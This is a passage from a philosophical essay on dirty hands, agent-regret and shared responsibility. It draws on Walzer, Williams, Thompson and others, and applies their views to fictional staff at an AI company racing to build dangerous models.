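Kai Nielsen is the best-known of them. Nielsen (2007), in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, argues that people who do terrible things to prevent something worse are not guilty of moral crimes. De Wijze (2022), in *Are ‘Dirty Hands’ Possible?*, quotes this answer from an earlier version of the paper. In Nielsen's view, an act that would be horribly wrong in normal circumstances is not wrong when every option leads to evil and this one is the least evil, because the person who chooses it does what he ought to do. Nielsen accepts that such a person may feel guilty, but he distinguishes feeling guilty from being guilty. He thinks these decisions are hard enough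 without philosophers adding an artificial dilemma.

De Wijze, who defends the idea of dirty hands, sets out the reasoning behind this objection. The prisoner's suffering counts against torture, and the lives of the people in the apartment buildings count for it. To call the act right or wrong is to state the verdict we reach after weighing all the reasons on both sides. There can be only one verdict on an act, so the torture cannot have been both right and wrong.

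Michael Stocker replies in *Dirty Hands and Ordinary Life* (1989) that the wrong counts twice, but only once in the decision. When the politician decides what to do, the wrong counts against the act, but other reasons outweigh it. It counts again afterwards, as something bad about what he did and as the object of his moral emotions. Similarly, if a company earns £10 million and pays a £2 million fine, its profit of £8 million already takes the fine into account, but the accounts can still list the fine separately without subtracting it again. The overall verdict on the politician's act already takes the wrong into account, but there is still reason to recognise the wrong separately.

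Stocker's distinction also answers the charge that Judith would be counting the 20,000 expected deaths twice if she raised them again after deciding to join, because she can raise them without changing her calculation. But it does not follow that she wronged anyone. The army medic who amputates without enough anaesthetic can count her patient's pain in her decision and regret it afterwards without having wronged him. Stocker needs a further reason to think that what remains in a case of dirty hands is a wrong and not just something bad. His reason is that the act violates or betrays people.

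Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, explains this in terms of rights. Eggert accepts that it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people, even if doing so kills one person on another track. Saving the five justifies the act, but it has nothing to do with the one person's right not to be killed. He did not give up that right or do anything to lose it, so the person who diverted the trolley infringed it and may owe amends. The same reasoning applies to the prisoner.

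A critic could say that the prisoner's right against torture always had an exception for cases like this, just as the cabin owner's right may have had an exception for hikers in a blizzard. Eggert objects that rights are supposed to help us work out what we may do to people, and they cannot do that if we first decide what we may do and then define the rights to fit. The exception is also harder to believe in here than in the cabin case, because it would mean that the prisoner had no right against torture that night. These replies will not persuade a strict utilitarian, who does not think people have rights of this kind. But unlike the argument from guilt, Eggert's argument gives a reason to believe the prisoner was wronged that does not depend on the torturer's guilt.

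The claim that a dirty-handed act is both right and wrong is inconsistent if both words express a final verdict on the act. De Wijze tries to defend something close to this claim by questioning the principle that "ought" implies "can". He borrows a comparison with chess, in which a player must move the king out of check and may not move it into check. At checkmate the player cannot do both, yet the rules still apply. The comparison helps to show that every option might be forbidden, but not how one of the forbidden options could also be the right one.

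Eggert's reading is consistent because an act can be permissible all things considered and still breach a duty to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another consistent reading, in which the act is morally wrong but something other than morality, such as political necessity, sometimes overrules morality. This suits Machiavelli better than Walzer, who thinks there is a moral case for what his politicians do. A third consistent reading is that the act is right by a utilitarian standard and wrong by the standard of people's rights. This is close to some of Walzer's wording, but it leaves open which standard should decide what the politician does.

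Of these readings, Eggert's best supports the view that the politician acted rightly and still owes something, but it supports less than Walzer claimed. It gives the prisoner a complaint and perhaps a claim to compensation, but it does not show that the politician deserves punishment. Walzer himself cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that what remains after someone breaks a rule for good reasons may be a duty to make reparations, which Nozick did not call guilt.

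### After the election

Some critics accept that people can get dirty hands but think Walzer misunderstood what it is like. Tillyris (2015), in *‘Learning how not to be good’*, argues that Walzer's account is too "static". In it, an innocent man faces a crisis, does something terrible, is punished and becomes clean again. Tillyris thinks this misses Machiavelli's point that a ruler has to learn how not to *be* good, which means becoming a different sort of person rather than just doing a bad thing now and then.

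Tillyris calls Walzer's candidate Ned and asks what happens to him after he wins. Ned has to decide whether to give the ward boss the contracts, and whether to make another deal before the next election. The second deal will probably trouble him less than the first, because his record is no longer clean, and he will have more to lose by refusing it, because he now holds office. Tillyris therefore expects Ned to get used to such deals rather than suffer more with each one.

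Ned also cannot easily confess and accept a penalty. If he tells the public about the deal, his opponents will use it against him and he may lose the office he made the deal to win. If he hides it, he deceives the public as well. Tillyris takes an example from Walzer, the British bombing of German cities. Walzer saw Britain's failure to honour Arthur Harris, who had led the bombing, as a kind of atonement after the war. Tillyris replies that the government had approved the killing of civilians while publicly denying it, and that Harris, who defended the policy openly, made a convenient scapegoat.

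The torture case has a similar problem. Tillyris cites Henry Shue's point that torture takes training and experience. A leader who wants torture to work in an emergency needs people who have already practised it, and he probably has to keep them secret, so he would have dirty hands long before anyone planted a bomb.

Walzer could answer some of this. He said that the problem arises "systematically and frequently" in politics. And politicians who stop feeling guilty may still be guilty, because a feeling can be fitting even when nobody has it. Tillyris's objection is stronger against Walzer's claim that we can recognise a good politician by his dirty hands. If Ned has to hide what he did to stay in office, the public will see only what he chooses to show and never his guilt.

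Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, worries about how the theory affects politicians who believe it, because it is flattering to be told that the best politicians ruin themselves for everybody else. He draws on Weber's warning that politicians are prone to vanity and enjoy feeling that they influence history. Hall thinks a responsible politician would strongly resist anyone who told him that he had to commit a moral crime. Walzer also wanted politicians to be slow to override moral rules, but he relied on their scruples to restrain them, and a vain politician can fake scruples.

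Judith's choice is more like Ned's career than like a single decision about a bomb, because she decides again whether to stay each time the company trains a more powerful model. Her work will probably seem more normal to her each year, and by the third she will have friends at the company and more of its shares. If she feels less guilty by then, she may have learned that her work does more good than she thought, or she may only have got used to it.

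## Whether dirty hands are confined to political office

Judith has never run for office, so if only politicians can get dirty hands, Walzer's argument does not apply to her, however much her choice resembles the ones he described. Walzer singled out politicians for three reasons. They claim to act in our name while also serving themselves, because success brings them power and glory. They also rule over us, and they use violence against foreigners and sometimes against us.

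Walzer admitted that business people hustle and lie too, but he thought they merely cater to our interests, whereas a politician claims to be doing it for all of us. He thought ruling also included taking chances for the greater good that put some of us in danger. Politics is the politician's adventure, he wrote, and "it is not always ours". He therefore thought it reasonable to be a little frightened of anyone who seeks the power to take such chances every day.

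These three reasons help explain why politicians get dirty hands so often, but someone can have dirty hands even when not all three apply. The candidate who makes a deal with the ward boss does not yet rule anybody, and nobody in that story uses violence. Walzer even thought people should sometimes get their hands dirty in private life.

### The case for keeping the term to politics

Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, describe a stricter tradition, going back to Machiavelli, in which the problem arises only when the duties of public life conflict with private morality. Giovanni Giorgini defends a view of this kind, holding that morality and politics are separate spheres with incompatible demands. Christopher Finlay thinks the need for violence explains why the problem is so pressing in politics, though he allows that people can get dirty hands for other reasons.

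Restricting dirty hands to political office has some merit, because a ruler who refuses to lie may lose a city full of people who rely on him, while a merchant may lose only his business. But people outside politics can also have many others depending on their decisions. The head of a large hospital in an epidemic is responsible for more lives than most mayors. Walzer later thought that political communities in an emergency may do things that individuals may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his admission that he could not explain this without giving communal life "a kind of transcendence that I don't believe it to have".

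A better reason for caution is that the term becomes useless if it covers everything unpleasant. The encyclopedia's example is a politician who gives a ministry to a coalition partner instead of a better-qualified colleague. This is painful for both colleagues, but it isn't immoral. Some writing on business uses the term this broadly. Nick and de Wijze cite Kaptein and Wempe, who argue that managers may get dirty hands when they dismiss staff to increase returns. But an employee who gets proper notice and fair severance pay may not have been wronged.

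### Lawyers, police officers and aid workers

Williams wrote that the distasteful things politicians do are "in no way confined to politics". He expected them wherever people bargain over large interests without settled rules, including in the more active kinds of business. He thought people condemn them more in politics because politicians claim to serve something higher than their own interests. By that reasoning, people would also condemn them more in a company that claims to work for the benefit of humanity.

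Williams looked most closely at lawyers, who may have to harass a witness or press a rich client's formal advantage against somebody much poorer. Charles Fried had defended such conduct by comparing a lawyer to a friend, since most people think we may favour our friends over strangers. Williams objected that nobody gets paid to be a friend, and that an honourable person might not have friends like some lawyers' clients.

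Williams then considered a more troubling argument. It is bad for people to have legal rights that nobody can enforce. Enforcing some of those rights involves disagreeable acts, and any lawyer who is really effective at it must be "fairly horrible". It is therefore good that some lawyers are fairly horrible. A common reply is that these lawyers act in a professional role within a desirable system, so what they do at work does not show what they are like. Williams thought this reply was obviously limited, because a person's profession is itself a fact about that person.

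Even if the argument succeeds, Williams thought the public could live with horrible lawyers, because they work in a fairly narrow area and their clients have no reason to regret that they are horrible. Lawyers also conceal things mainly from the other side, whereas politicians, who work in a much wider area, conceal things from the electorate.

People at an AI company who say they are only doing their jobs are using the lawyers' defence, but it fits them less well. A court has a judge to decide between the sides. No one does this for companies racing to build a dangerous technology, and their own customers are among the people in danger. Professional duties also have limits. The encyclopedia describes a counsellor at the University of California whose client said he planned to kill his former girlfriend, Tatiana Tarasoff. The counsellor told the police but did not warn her, and the client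 murdered her. A court later held that the counsellor should have warned her or her family. If a danger to one person can override a duty of confidentiality, it is hard to see how a duty to an employer could outweigh a danger to everybody.

Other professions provide clearer cases of dirty hands. Nick and de Wijze discuss police officers who violate a violent criminal's rights to find a hostage, which is close to Walzer's torture case. They also cite Deborah Zion's work on doctors in unjust societies, who may have to choose between giving treatment they consider unethical and giving none. In both cases a particular person might have a complaint, and whether the officer or doctor holds political office makes no difference to that person. Stocker also rejects the restriction to politics.

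Aid workers are a harder case and resemble Judith more closely. Armed factions in refugee camps have seized food and medicine from aid agencies and used these supplies to keep fighting. The agencies must either leave and abandon people who are suffering, or stay and help to prolong the war. According to the encyclopedia, Jennifer Rubenstein argues that the agencies have "spattered" hands rather than dirty ones, because they do not intend the harm and other people cause it.

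Judith doesn't intend to speed up the race either. But the factions exploit aid against the agencies' wishes, whereas Judith's company pays her well for work that serves a purpose she knew about when she took the job. Her hands are dirtier than the aid workers', although the harm she contributes to is still a side effect.

### A chief executive, a researcher and an engineer

Suppose Judith's company has a chief executive, Helen, and an engineer, Tom, who works on making its models cheaper to run. Helen often says that the company is building AI for everyone's benefit, and she will become extremely rich if it succeeds. Walzer's first reason applies to her almost perfectly. It also applies to Judith, who earns a great deal for work that she says makes the public safer.

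Tom makes no such claim. He likes the work and the pay, and does not think much about the danger. On this point, he is more like one of Walzer's ordinary entrepreneurs. That does not make him innocent, but dirty hands require an act that is right on balance, and nobody has yet given a reason why his work is. If it is wrong to make dangerous models cheaper, he has done wrong without having dirty hands.

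Walzer's second reason applies only in part to Helen, Judith and Tom. Helen cannot tax people or forbid them to do things, but she does take risks that endanger them, and they cannot opt out. She also needs the confidence in her own judgement that Walzer thought presumptuous in anyone. Judith has some influence over the danger, because a bad result on one of her tests may delay a release. Tom adds slightly to the danger but has no say in how much of it the company accepts.

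None of them uses violence. If one of the company's models killed people, that would be a terrible harm, but Helen would not have threatened anybody or ordered a killing. The case for restricting dirty hands to politics looks strongest here, but if violence were essential to the idea, Walzer's candidate could not have dirty hands either.

### Nobody elected them

People can have dirty hands without having won an election. A politician can say that the voters chose him to make hard decisions, whereas Helen got her job from a board of directors. But the assassins in Camus's play, whom Walzer admired for accepting their punishment, had no mandate from anybody. Nick and de Wijze also cite Patrick Taylor Smith's work on revolutionaries, who seize power on their own authority and disrupt relationships that people value in the speculative hope of replacing them with something better. Helen has not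 seized power, but she too is risking other people's lives on her own authority.

Still, winning an election makes a difference. A politician in office has a duty to protect the public, and Walzer thought that one who refused to get his hands dirty might be failing in that duty. If Helen closed her company tomorrow, she would let down her investors and customers, but none of them chose her to protect them. She therefore has to justify the danger entirely by its expected results, while a politician can add that protecting people is his job.

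An election may also spread the responsibility. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that democratic officials act "for us" and "with others", so any guilt belongs to all citizens. On this view, officials don't have to suffer on everyone's behalf, and people can turn to compensating the victims. According to *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), Thompson thought the problem kept its full force only when officials acted in secret.

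Dobel objected that leaders do much to produce the consent they rely on. Some citizens consent only afterwards, and others because they trust whoever is promoting the policy. He thought Robert McNamara should bear more of the blame for escalating the Vietnam War because McNamara had used his personal credibility to keep the policy going. The encyclopedia adds the objection that choosing people to govern does not authorise them to use any means they like, just as hiring a debt collector does not authorise him to torture the debtor.

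Helen can share less of her responsibility than Thompson thought politicians could. Millions of people may use her models, but buying a product does not mean agreeing to a risk that it will kill everyone. Her government may allow her to build them, but it cannot consent for people in other countries.

But winning an election does not answer the victim's complaint. The rebel in Walzer's torture case lives in a colony and presumably had no vote in the election that brought the politician to power. He would have the same complaint against an unelected torturer, so the analogy still holds on the central question of whether somebody has been wronged. The missing mandate makes Helen's position worse than a politician's, because it weakens her justification and leaves fewer people to share whatever she owes. It also strengthens the Leeds schoolteacher's objection to Judith that nobody gave her the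 authority. If Parliament had openly debated the risk and voted to accept it, the teacher would at least have had a say.

Helen's decision may also have belonged to the public in the first place. In *The Conduct of Politics*, Wendt (2026) follows Jeremy Waldron in thinking that people need politics when they must reach a common decision but disagree about what it should be. Whether to risk building a technology that could kill everyone is such a decision, because people cannot each choose their own level of risk. Wendt notes that politicians in democracies at least try to justify their actions to citizens.

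Thompson (1991), in *The Paradoxes of Political Ethics*, told an audience of government ethics officers that officials answer to all citizens and not just to their own consciences. He criticised Senator Cranston for saying that only he could judge his own conduct because he had been there. Thompson was talking about public officials, and he observed that people who come from business are often shocked by how strict government rules are. But if Helen is making a decision that belongs to the public, a clear conscience is not enough for her either.

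### Joining of one's own accord

Walzer pointed out that both of his politicians had, in an important sense, chosen to face their dilemmas. He thought the rest of us probably have a right to avoid, if we can, positions that might force us to do terrible things. He compared this right to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. He thought good people would not be in a hurry to give it up, but might do so for the same reasons that lead them into politics.

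On this view, Judith was entitled to stay at the nonprofit. But a defendant who chooses to testify gives up the protection of silence, and the prosecution can use her answers against her. Walzer's comparison suggests that Judith similarly gave up her right to stay out when she left, so she cannot say that what she does at the company doesn't count because the job requires it.

Nick and Walzer disagree about whether someone can still keep their hands clean after joining a risky project. Walzer thinks that a politician who refuses to order torture fails to protect his citizens but keeps his hands clean. Nick thinks that anyone who faces such a choice will violate an important moral value whatever they do. If Nick is right, people who want clean hands should think hardest before they accept a post.

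Judith volunteered, so she cannot use necessity as an excuse. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, observes that officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the options available to them. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship. The captain deserves sympathy if the storm surprised him, but less if he had seen the forecast and sailed anyway. Judith, too, knew the risks when she joined. But she defended joining as justified rather than excused, and it could be justified even though she had other choices.

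Victor Tadros makes a similar argument, which the encyclopedia discusses. He thinks people may join a war they know to be unjust so that it is fought with more restraint. According to the entry, it is doubtful whether a volunteer could realistically expect to restrain an army enough to make up for what it would require him to do. Judith has to answer the same doubt about her company. But soldiers face heavy pressure to kill when ordered to, whereas Judith can refuse an assignment or resign.

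Helen has a harder time pleading necessity. Stocker and de Wijze think people get dirty hands when someone else's immorality puts them in a situation where they must do wrong. Nick finds this account too narrow, but it fits Helen's defence that reckless competitors leave her no safe way to stop. But if she founded the company and its early success made those competitors hurry, she helped create the situation she now uses to justify continuing.

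Dobel describes a similar case from Thompson's work, that of Abe Beame, mayor of New York during a fiscal crisis. Thompson did not blame Beame for the measures he had to take as mayor. But Beame had earlier been the city's budget director and controller, and Thompson thought he deserved a large share of the blame for the practices that led to the crisis.

### Deciding, going along and carrying out

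Williams distinguished between people who originate a decision and people who go along with one that others have made. The same person can do both, depending on the decision. Helen decides when to release a model, and Judith and Tom go along with it. But Judith designs her own tests, and Tom thought of the technique that made the models cheaper. They cannot blame Helen for those decisions, even if she approved them.

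Williams thought the interesting problem for people who go along with a decision they disagree with was whether to resign. The argument for "working from within", he wrote, has "kept many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures for remarkably long periods". But he did not think people could decide by consequences alone, because some consequences depend on other people believing that the decision was not purely tactical. If Judith's colleagues think she resigned only to put pressure on Helen, they may take her resignation less seriously. Resigning affects a career politician's whole life in politics, so Williams thought it was especially hard to tell whether those who stay are committed to the work or just looking after their careers. If Judith stays, she may find it hard to tell which is true of her.

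Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that we should ask what each person caused and whether he or she acted freely and knowingly. He thought that holding only Helen responsible because she is in charge, or blaming the company as a whole, distorts responsibility. In his later work on organisations, he applied this to the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. If it excuses Tom, it also excuses the engineer who would have replaced him, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nothing else been enough to bring it about. This does not make Tom responsible for the whole outcome, because many other people contributed to it.

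Thompson also recommends describing outcomes precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused "the AI race", but easy to find out who released a model before Judith had finished testing it. Helen cannot escape responsibility for the early release by saying she did not know that a particular manager had skipped a test. If she set a tight deadline and rewarded people for meeting it, she should have known that somebody would probably skip tests.

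Junior staff are held to a lower standard, but they still bear some responsibility. According to the review of *Restoring Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson would judge a low-level official by what an average official could have achieved in the same circumstances. An average engineer could raise an objection or ask to work on something else, but probably could not stop a release. Dobel reports that Thompson also thought people who fight a policy are less responsible for it than people who push for it. Thompson held people with more knowledge or better access more responsible than people with less, which counts against Judith if she knows about a danger that Tom has never heard of.

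Judith might reply that release dates are not her job. Thompson accepted this excuse in most cases, but not for George Ball, an American official who opposed escalating the Vietnam War. When asked why he had not resigned, Ball answered that Vietnam was not his job, since his official duties concerned Western Europe. But President Johnson had made him a special adviser on Vietnam, and Ball took pride in that role. If Helen regularly asks Judith whether a model is safe to release, Judith is in much the same position as Ball, whatever her contract says.

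Thompson thinks the harm an organisation does may be greater than all its members' individual faults put together. He therefore wants each organisation to make particular people responsible for finding and correcting defects in how the organisation works. Those people need to know the organisation well and to be independent of it, and he admits that these requirements can conflict. Judith knows the models well enough to do this job at her company, but she receives half her pay in its shares.

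## Agent-regret and harm done without fault

Unlike the politician who ordered the torture of a particular man, Judith, Tom and Helen have not chosen to harm anybody. If one of their company's models ever kills someone, it will be against their wishes. Williams coined the term "agent-regret" in his 1976 paper *Moral Luck* for what people feel about harm they caused, even by accident. The revised 1981 version of the paper is on the website Information Philosopher.

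In Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams expects the driver to feel differently from anyone who saw it happen, even a passenger in the cab, unless the passenger thinks he could have prevented it. People will try to comfort the driver by telling him it was not his fault, and Williams thinks they are right to. But he also thinks we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

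### What only the driver can feel

Anyone who hears about the accident can regret it, because ordinary regret requires only the thought that it would have been better if things had gone otherwise. But only the driver can feel agent-regret. He thinks that *he* killed the child, which makes him imagine what he might have done instead, such as taking another road. He also wants to do something for the family, even if it can only be a gesture.

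Williams suggests a test for whether someone feels agent-regret. If the person's unease would be settled by an insurer compensating the victim, with somebody else having paid the premiums, he regards his act "externally", as he might regard anyone else's. *Bernard Williams on regarding one’s own action purely externally* (Wojtowicz, 2018) gives the example of Maddie, who accidentally smashes Zack's vase. She might think it a shame that somebody broke the vase, and fair that she pay for it, but be content if an insurer paid instead. She would then regret her own action only as another of Zack's friends might.

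Williams thinks this attitude is acceptable for some losses but not others, partly because insurance cannot make up for everything. The driver cannot compensate the parents for the loss of their child. He may still want to make amends, and if he can do nothing for them, he may express that wish in some other way.

Agent-regret also differs from regretting a decision overall. The driver wishes he had not gone that way but has no reason to think he decided badly when he set out. Williams says that when two duties conflict, people can regret having to act as they did without wishing, all things considered, that they had acted otherwise. Judith could therefore regret helping to speed up her company's models and still be glad she took the job.

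Most accounts assume that the driver regrets the death first, and regrets his action because it caused the death. Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, argues that people can regret what they did without regretting the result. A rifleman in a firing squad may believe that a convict deserves to die, want the state to execute him, and still regret having killed him. Wojtowicz thinks this explains why squads use blanks, as in Walzer's example. The blanks would be pointless if the men could regret only the execution itself. In another example, a driver regrets accidentally running over a man he has long wished dead, though he would have celebrated if someone else had been driving.

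These cases show that such a feeling is possible, but not that it is fitting, since the rifleman may only be squeamish. The cases do show that Judith can still regret her own part in the harm, however much good her work does.

### Why should luck make a difference?

Sussman points out in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that the driver's position is odd. It seems that he ought to blame himself in some way, although everyone else knows exactly what he knows and ought not to blame him. He should ask the parents to forgive him, and they should reply that there is nothing to forgive. Yet if he did not ask because he had already worked out their answer, we would think worse of him, even though he would be correct.

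One explanation is that the driver cannot be sure he was blameless. People tend to judge themselves leniently, and apologizing unnecessarily does less harm than failing to apologize when an apology is due. He may therefore do well to act as if he were at fault until someone less biased clears him. Sussman thinks this could make a tendency to feel agent-regret a sign of good character even if the feeling itself were irrational.

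MacKenzie (2017) objects in *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* that agent-regret can occur when there is no doubt to resolve. Suppose you make clam chowder for a friend who has a shellfish allergy that neither of you knows about, and she spends a week in hospital. You are clearly not at fault, but it would be odd if you felt no worse about it than anyone else did.

Julie Tannenbaum argues that the driver breached no duty, but that his action still fell short of his values, because he cares about children's lives and he ended one. In feeling agent-regret, he correctly recognizes this failure, whereas guilt would wrongly imply that he had breached a duty. This explanation does not depend on doubt. On her account, Judith could think she was entitled to take her job and still find that some of her work there goes against what she cares about.

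MacKenzie discusses Tannenbaum's comparison of the driver to a tennis player who loses because of the wind. Both fail to do what they set out to do, but we might admire a player who shrugged off the defeat, and we wouldn't admire a driver who shrugged off the child's death. One reply is that a death matters far more, but MacKenzie asks why, if caring about other people's lives is what counts, we should feel this way about what we do and not about what we fail to prevent. She also thinks the driver should apologise because he feels he owes the parents an apology, not to reaffirm his own values.

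Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, changes the example so that the driver is slightly negligent because he has put off having his brakes checked. A second driver has done the same, but no child runs in front of him. Wolf thinks the two deserve equal blame, yet the first ought to feel worse and do more. The first driver might be right to say that he was no worse than the thousands of other people who neglect their brakes, but it would disturb us that he believed the child's death had so little to do with him.

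Wolf says he would lack an unnamed virtue, the willingness to take more responsibility for the effects of one's actions than an impartial observer would assign. People who have it offer to pay for a vase they broke even when it is unclear whether they were at fault. The offer is partly generous, but we also expect it from the person who broke the vase, whereas the same offer from a bystander would seem generous and slightly puzzling. Wolf thinks that people who identify only with their intentions, rather than their effects, cut themselves off from everyone they affect. Taking more responsibility is not always better, because the virtue requires offering the right amount to the right person.

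Sussman doubts that this explains agent-regret. People also affect the world by failing to act, so it is unclear why the virtue should concern mainly the harm they cause. Without self-reproach, all that remains is the driver's wish that he had not been the one who did it, and his wife could wish the same.

### An apology the parents should refuse

Sussman's own explanation starts just before the accident. The driver was innocent, but he was also a threat to the child, and a bystander might have been entitled to ram the lorry to stop it. Bad luck had made enemies of people who had done nothing wrong, and afterwards they need to acknowledge together that they are no longer enemies. There is no ritual for this, so they borrow apology and forgiveness. The driver apologises expecting the parents to say he need not, much as Sussman offers to pay for dinner knowing that a richer father will insist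 on paying. If the parents never absolve the driver, he may eventually absolve himself.

This account explains why people who regret the harm they do by accident do not take equal pride in accidental good, since doing good does not make them anyone's enemy. The account is less useful for Judith. If her estimates are right, her work makes the schoolteacher in Leeds safer on the whole, so it is hard to see her as the teacher's enemy, even for a moment.

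MacKenzie thinks agent-regret belongs to a social practice for coping with bad luck, just as embarrassment belongs to etiquette. She imagines a man who arrives at a black-tie wedding in jeans and a ripped T-shirt because the airline lost his luggage. He is embarrassed and apologises, and the couple tell him he has no need to, although they might have minded if he hadn't. Nobody thinks his embarrassment has to match a theory of blame. Similarly, the driver accepts the role of "bad guy", which gives the parents someone to be angry with and perhaps, later, to forgive. MacKenzie thinks we can ask whether a person's agent-regret follows the rules of this practice and whether the practice does any good, but not whether agent-regret is justified in itself by our usual standard of responsibility.

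If she is right, the puzzle disappears, but the driver might still complain that the practice is unfair to him. It helps the parents by treating him partly as if he had done something wrong.

Wojtowicz raises this worry in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, which discusses Patricia, a woman whose story appeared in the *New Yorker*. The sun blinded her while she was driving, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. Her friends kept telling her that it was "just an accident", and she could not bear it. She wrote to the state's attorney asking to go to prison.

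Wojtowicz assumes for the sake of argument that Patricia was not at fault, and suggests that her friends made it sound as if the death had merely happened to her. Punishment would at least have acknowledged that she had killed someone. But it would also have implied that she had done wrong, and treating her like a drunk driver would make drunk driving seem less serious. Wojtowicz therefore looks for ways to recognise what Patricia did without blaming her, and suggests that restorative justice and accident compensation law might offer guidance.

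### Between the driver and the politician

The politician chose to harm his prisoner, who has a complaint even if the order was justified. The child's parents may be just as angry, but they have no such complaint against the lorry driver, who did not choose the harm and did nothing wrong.

Judith's position is somewhere between the two. Her work speeds up dangerous models only as a side effect, but she expects this and has estimated how many deaths it will cause. The driver also knew that driving can kill people, though he had no reason to expect that his own trip would.

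The owner of a haulage company may be a better comparison. Suppose she runs 5,000 lorries and knows from experience that they will kill about two people a year, however carefully her drivers drive. She doesn't intend those deaths or know who will die. But unlike her drivers, she can't treat the deaths as a surprise, because she planned her business knowing they would happen. Judith is like this company's head of safety, who prevents some deaths and also helps the business to grow.

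Most people would still say the owner may run her lorries. The public sets the rules for road haulage, requires insurance and gets its food delivered. It has made no comparable decision to accept the risk Judith's company is taking. If that gives the teacher a complaint, agent-regret alone is too mild a response from Judith, because it would treat a harm she foresaw and accepted as an accident. Even if the teacher has no complaint, agent-regret could still be fitting should the company's models kill people.

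Judith also differs from the driver in that she keeps doing the same thing. Sussman notes that a faultless driver need not resolve to drive differently. But if he hit a child on the same road every year, he could no longer call it bad luck.

### One engineer among thousands

Suppose a group of hospitals uses one of the company's models to check drug doses, and an error in the model leads to the deaths of forty patients. Three thousand people worked on the model. Tom carefully wrote and tested code that made it cheaper to run. Should he feel agent-regret?

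Williams allowed that people can feel agent-regret about actions in which they regard themselves as participants. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* is stricter and requires the person to have played a "determinative or decisive causal role" in the outcome. On this view, people who buy a losing lottery ticket do not feel agent-regret about losing, because the draw was wholly outside their control. By this standard, Tom could feel agent-regret if his code had caused the error, but probably not if the code had only made the model cheap enough for the hospitals to buy.

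This condition seems too strict when people act together. If five riflemen hit a prisoner and any one of the bullets would have killed him, no single shot was decisive, but each man can still regret his part in the killing. Tom's part is smaller, because each rifleman aimed at the prisoner and did enough to kill him, whereas Tom's code could not have killed anyone by itself. He helped to build the model but did not kill the patients, so his regret should be about helping to build it.

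It makes more sense to ask how closely Tom's work was connected to the error than to divide the deaths among the staff, which would give him one seventy-fifth of a death. Under that division, a large enough company could leave its staff with almost nothing to regret, however many people it killed. If Tom's code had corrupted the doses, it would be troubling for him to feel better as soon as the insurers had paid the families. But it would be strange for a payroll clerk to lie awake over the deaths. If Tom only made the model cheaper, his case is less clear than either.

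Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, suggests a way to handle such cases without deciding exactly how much Tom caused. He distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. Some things lie at the edge, or penumbra, of a person's agency, such as what their child or country does, or the unforeseen effects of their own actions. Enoch argues that people can make themselves responsible for these things by an act of will, and that they sometimes have a duty to do so. He agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate, but thinks Williams drew the wrong conclusions from it. Boll (2024), in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, notes that philosophers now also ask whether people can take responsibility for what AI systems do.

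As MacKenzie explains Enoch's view, parents who take responsibility for something their child broke may come to owe an apology or the cost of the damage, though they do not become blameworthy. Parents who refuse to take responsibility fail as parents. On this view, Tom might not be responsible for the patients' deaths until he took responsibility for them, but others could still criticise him if he refused.

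Sussman objects that this is not really what the lorry driver feels. A parent who apologises for a child seems to feel something more like shame, combined with a promise to cover the child's debts. Sussman also thinks nobody could have a duty to answer for complete strangers, because then everyone would have to answer for everything.

Tom is more closely connected to his colleagues than to strangers, though less closely than a parent is to a child. He chose to work with them, and the company pays him out of what they earn together. The same is true of Judith as a shareholder. If a colleague's work makes the company do well, she will accept her part of the gain, so it would be unfair for her to say that the harm from that colleague's work has nothing to do with her.

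Helen has a stronger reason to take responsibility, because she runs the company. Wolf mentions that the head of an agency may offer to take the blame for harm its practices caused. An apology from Helen might mean something to the patients' families, whereas three thousand apologies from her staff would burden them. Tom might help the families more by telling investigators how his code worked.

If Tom began saying he had killed forty people, his friends should tell him that this was not true. But Patricia's anger suggests they should not tell him the deaths had nothing to do with him.

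## Which attitude fits justified participation in harm

Tom's and Judith's friends need something accurate to tell them. Judith's friends might think she should feel guilt, shame or remorse, or only regret for her part in what happened. De Wijze would add another possibility, which he calls tragic-remorse. These feelings look much alike from the outside, but they differ in what the person thinks has happened, whether she thinks she was at fault, whom she has in mind, and what she wants to do about it.

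| Attitude | What the person thinks | Does it imply fault? | Whom it mainly concerns | What it moves her to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | I did wrong and owe something for it | Yes | The people she owes | Confess, apologise, repay |
| Remorse | I wronged this person and wish I had not | Yes | The victim | Repair the harm and never repeat it |
| Shame | I am less than I should be | A failing, though not always a wrong act | Herself | Hide, or change |
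| Agent-regret | I caused this harm | No | The person harmed, and her own part in it | Make some gesture of repair |
| Tragic-remorse | I was right to do it, and I violated someone | A wrong, though a justified one | The victim, and her own integrity | Explain herself and repair what she can |

### Debts and stains

Guilt is the natural candidate if a justified act can still wrong somebody. Walzer thought it could, and called the politician who ordered torture guilty. Reis-Dennis argues in *Guilt* that guilt is more than self-blame. Reis-Dennis compares images of guilt from the Bible and Shakespeare, such as burdens, ghosts and bloodstains, and concludes that guilty people see their wrong as a debt that also stains them. Repayment or forgiveness removes the stain, but self-improvement cannot repay the debt. In *Hamlet*, Claudius tries to pray after murdering his brother, and realises that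 he cannot expect a pardon while he keeps the crown and the queen he killed for.

Someone who acted rightly can still owe something to the person she harmed. The minister who lied to pass her clean-water bill owes her colleague an explanation, and perhaps some help for his hospital. It is harder to see why she should also see herself as stained if she would be right to tell the same lie again. Remorse fits her even less well, because remorseful people wish they had acted differently, and she does not wish she had let the bill fail. She can still be sorry for what she did to her colleague.

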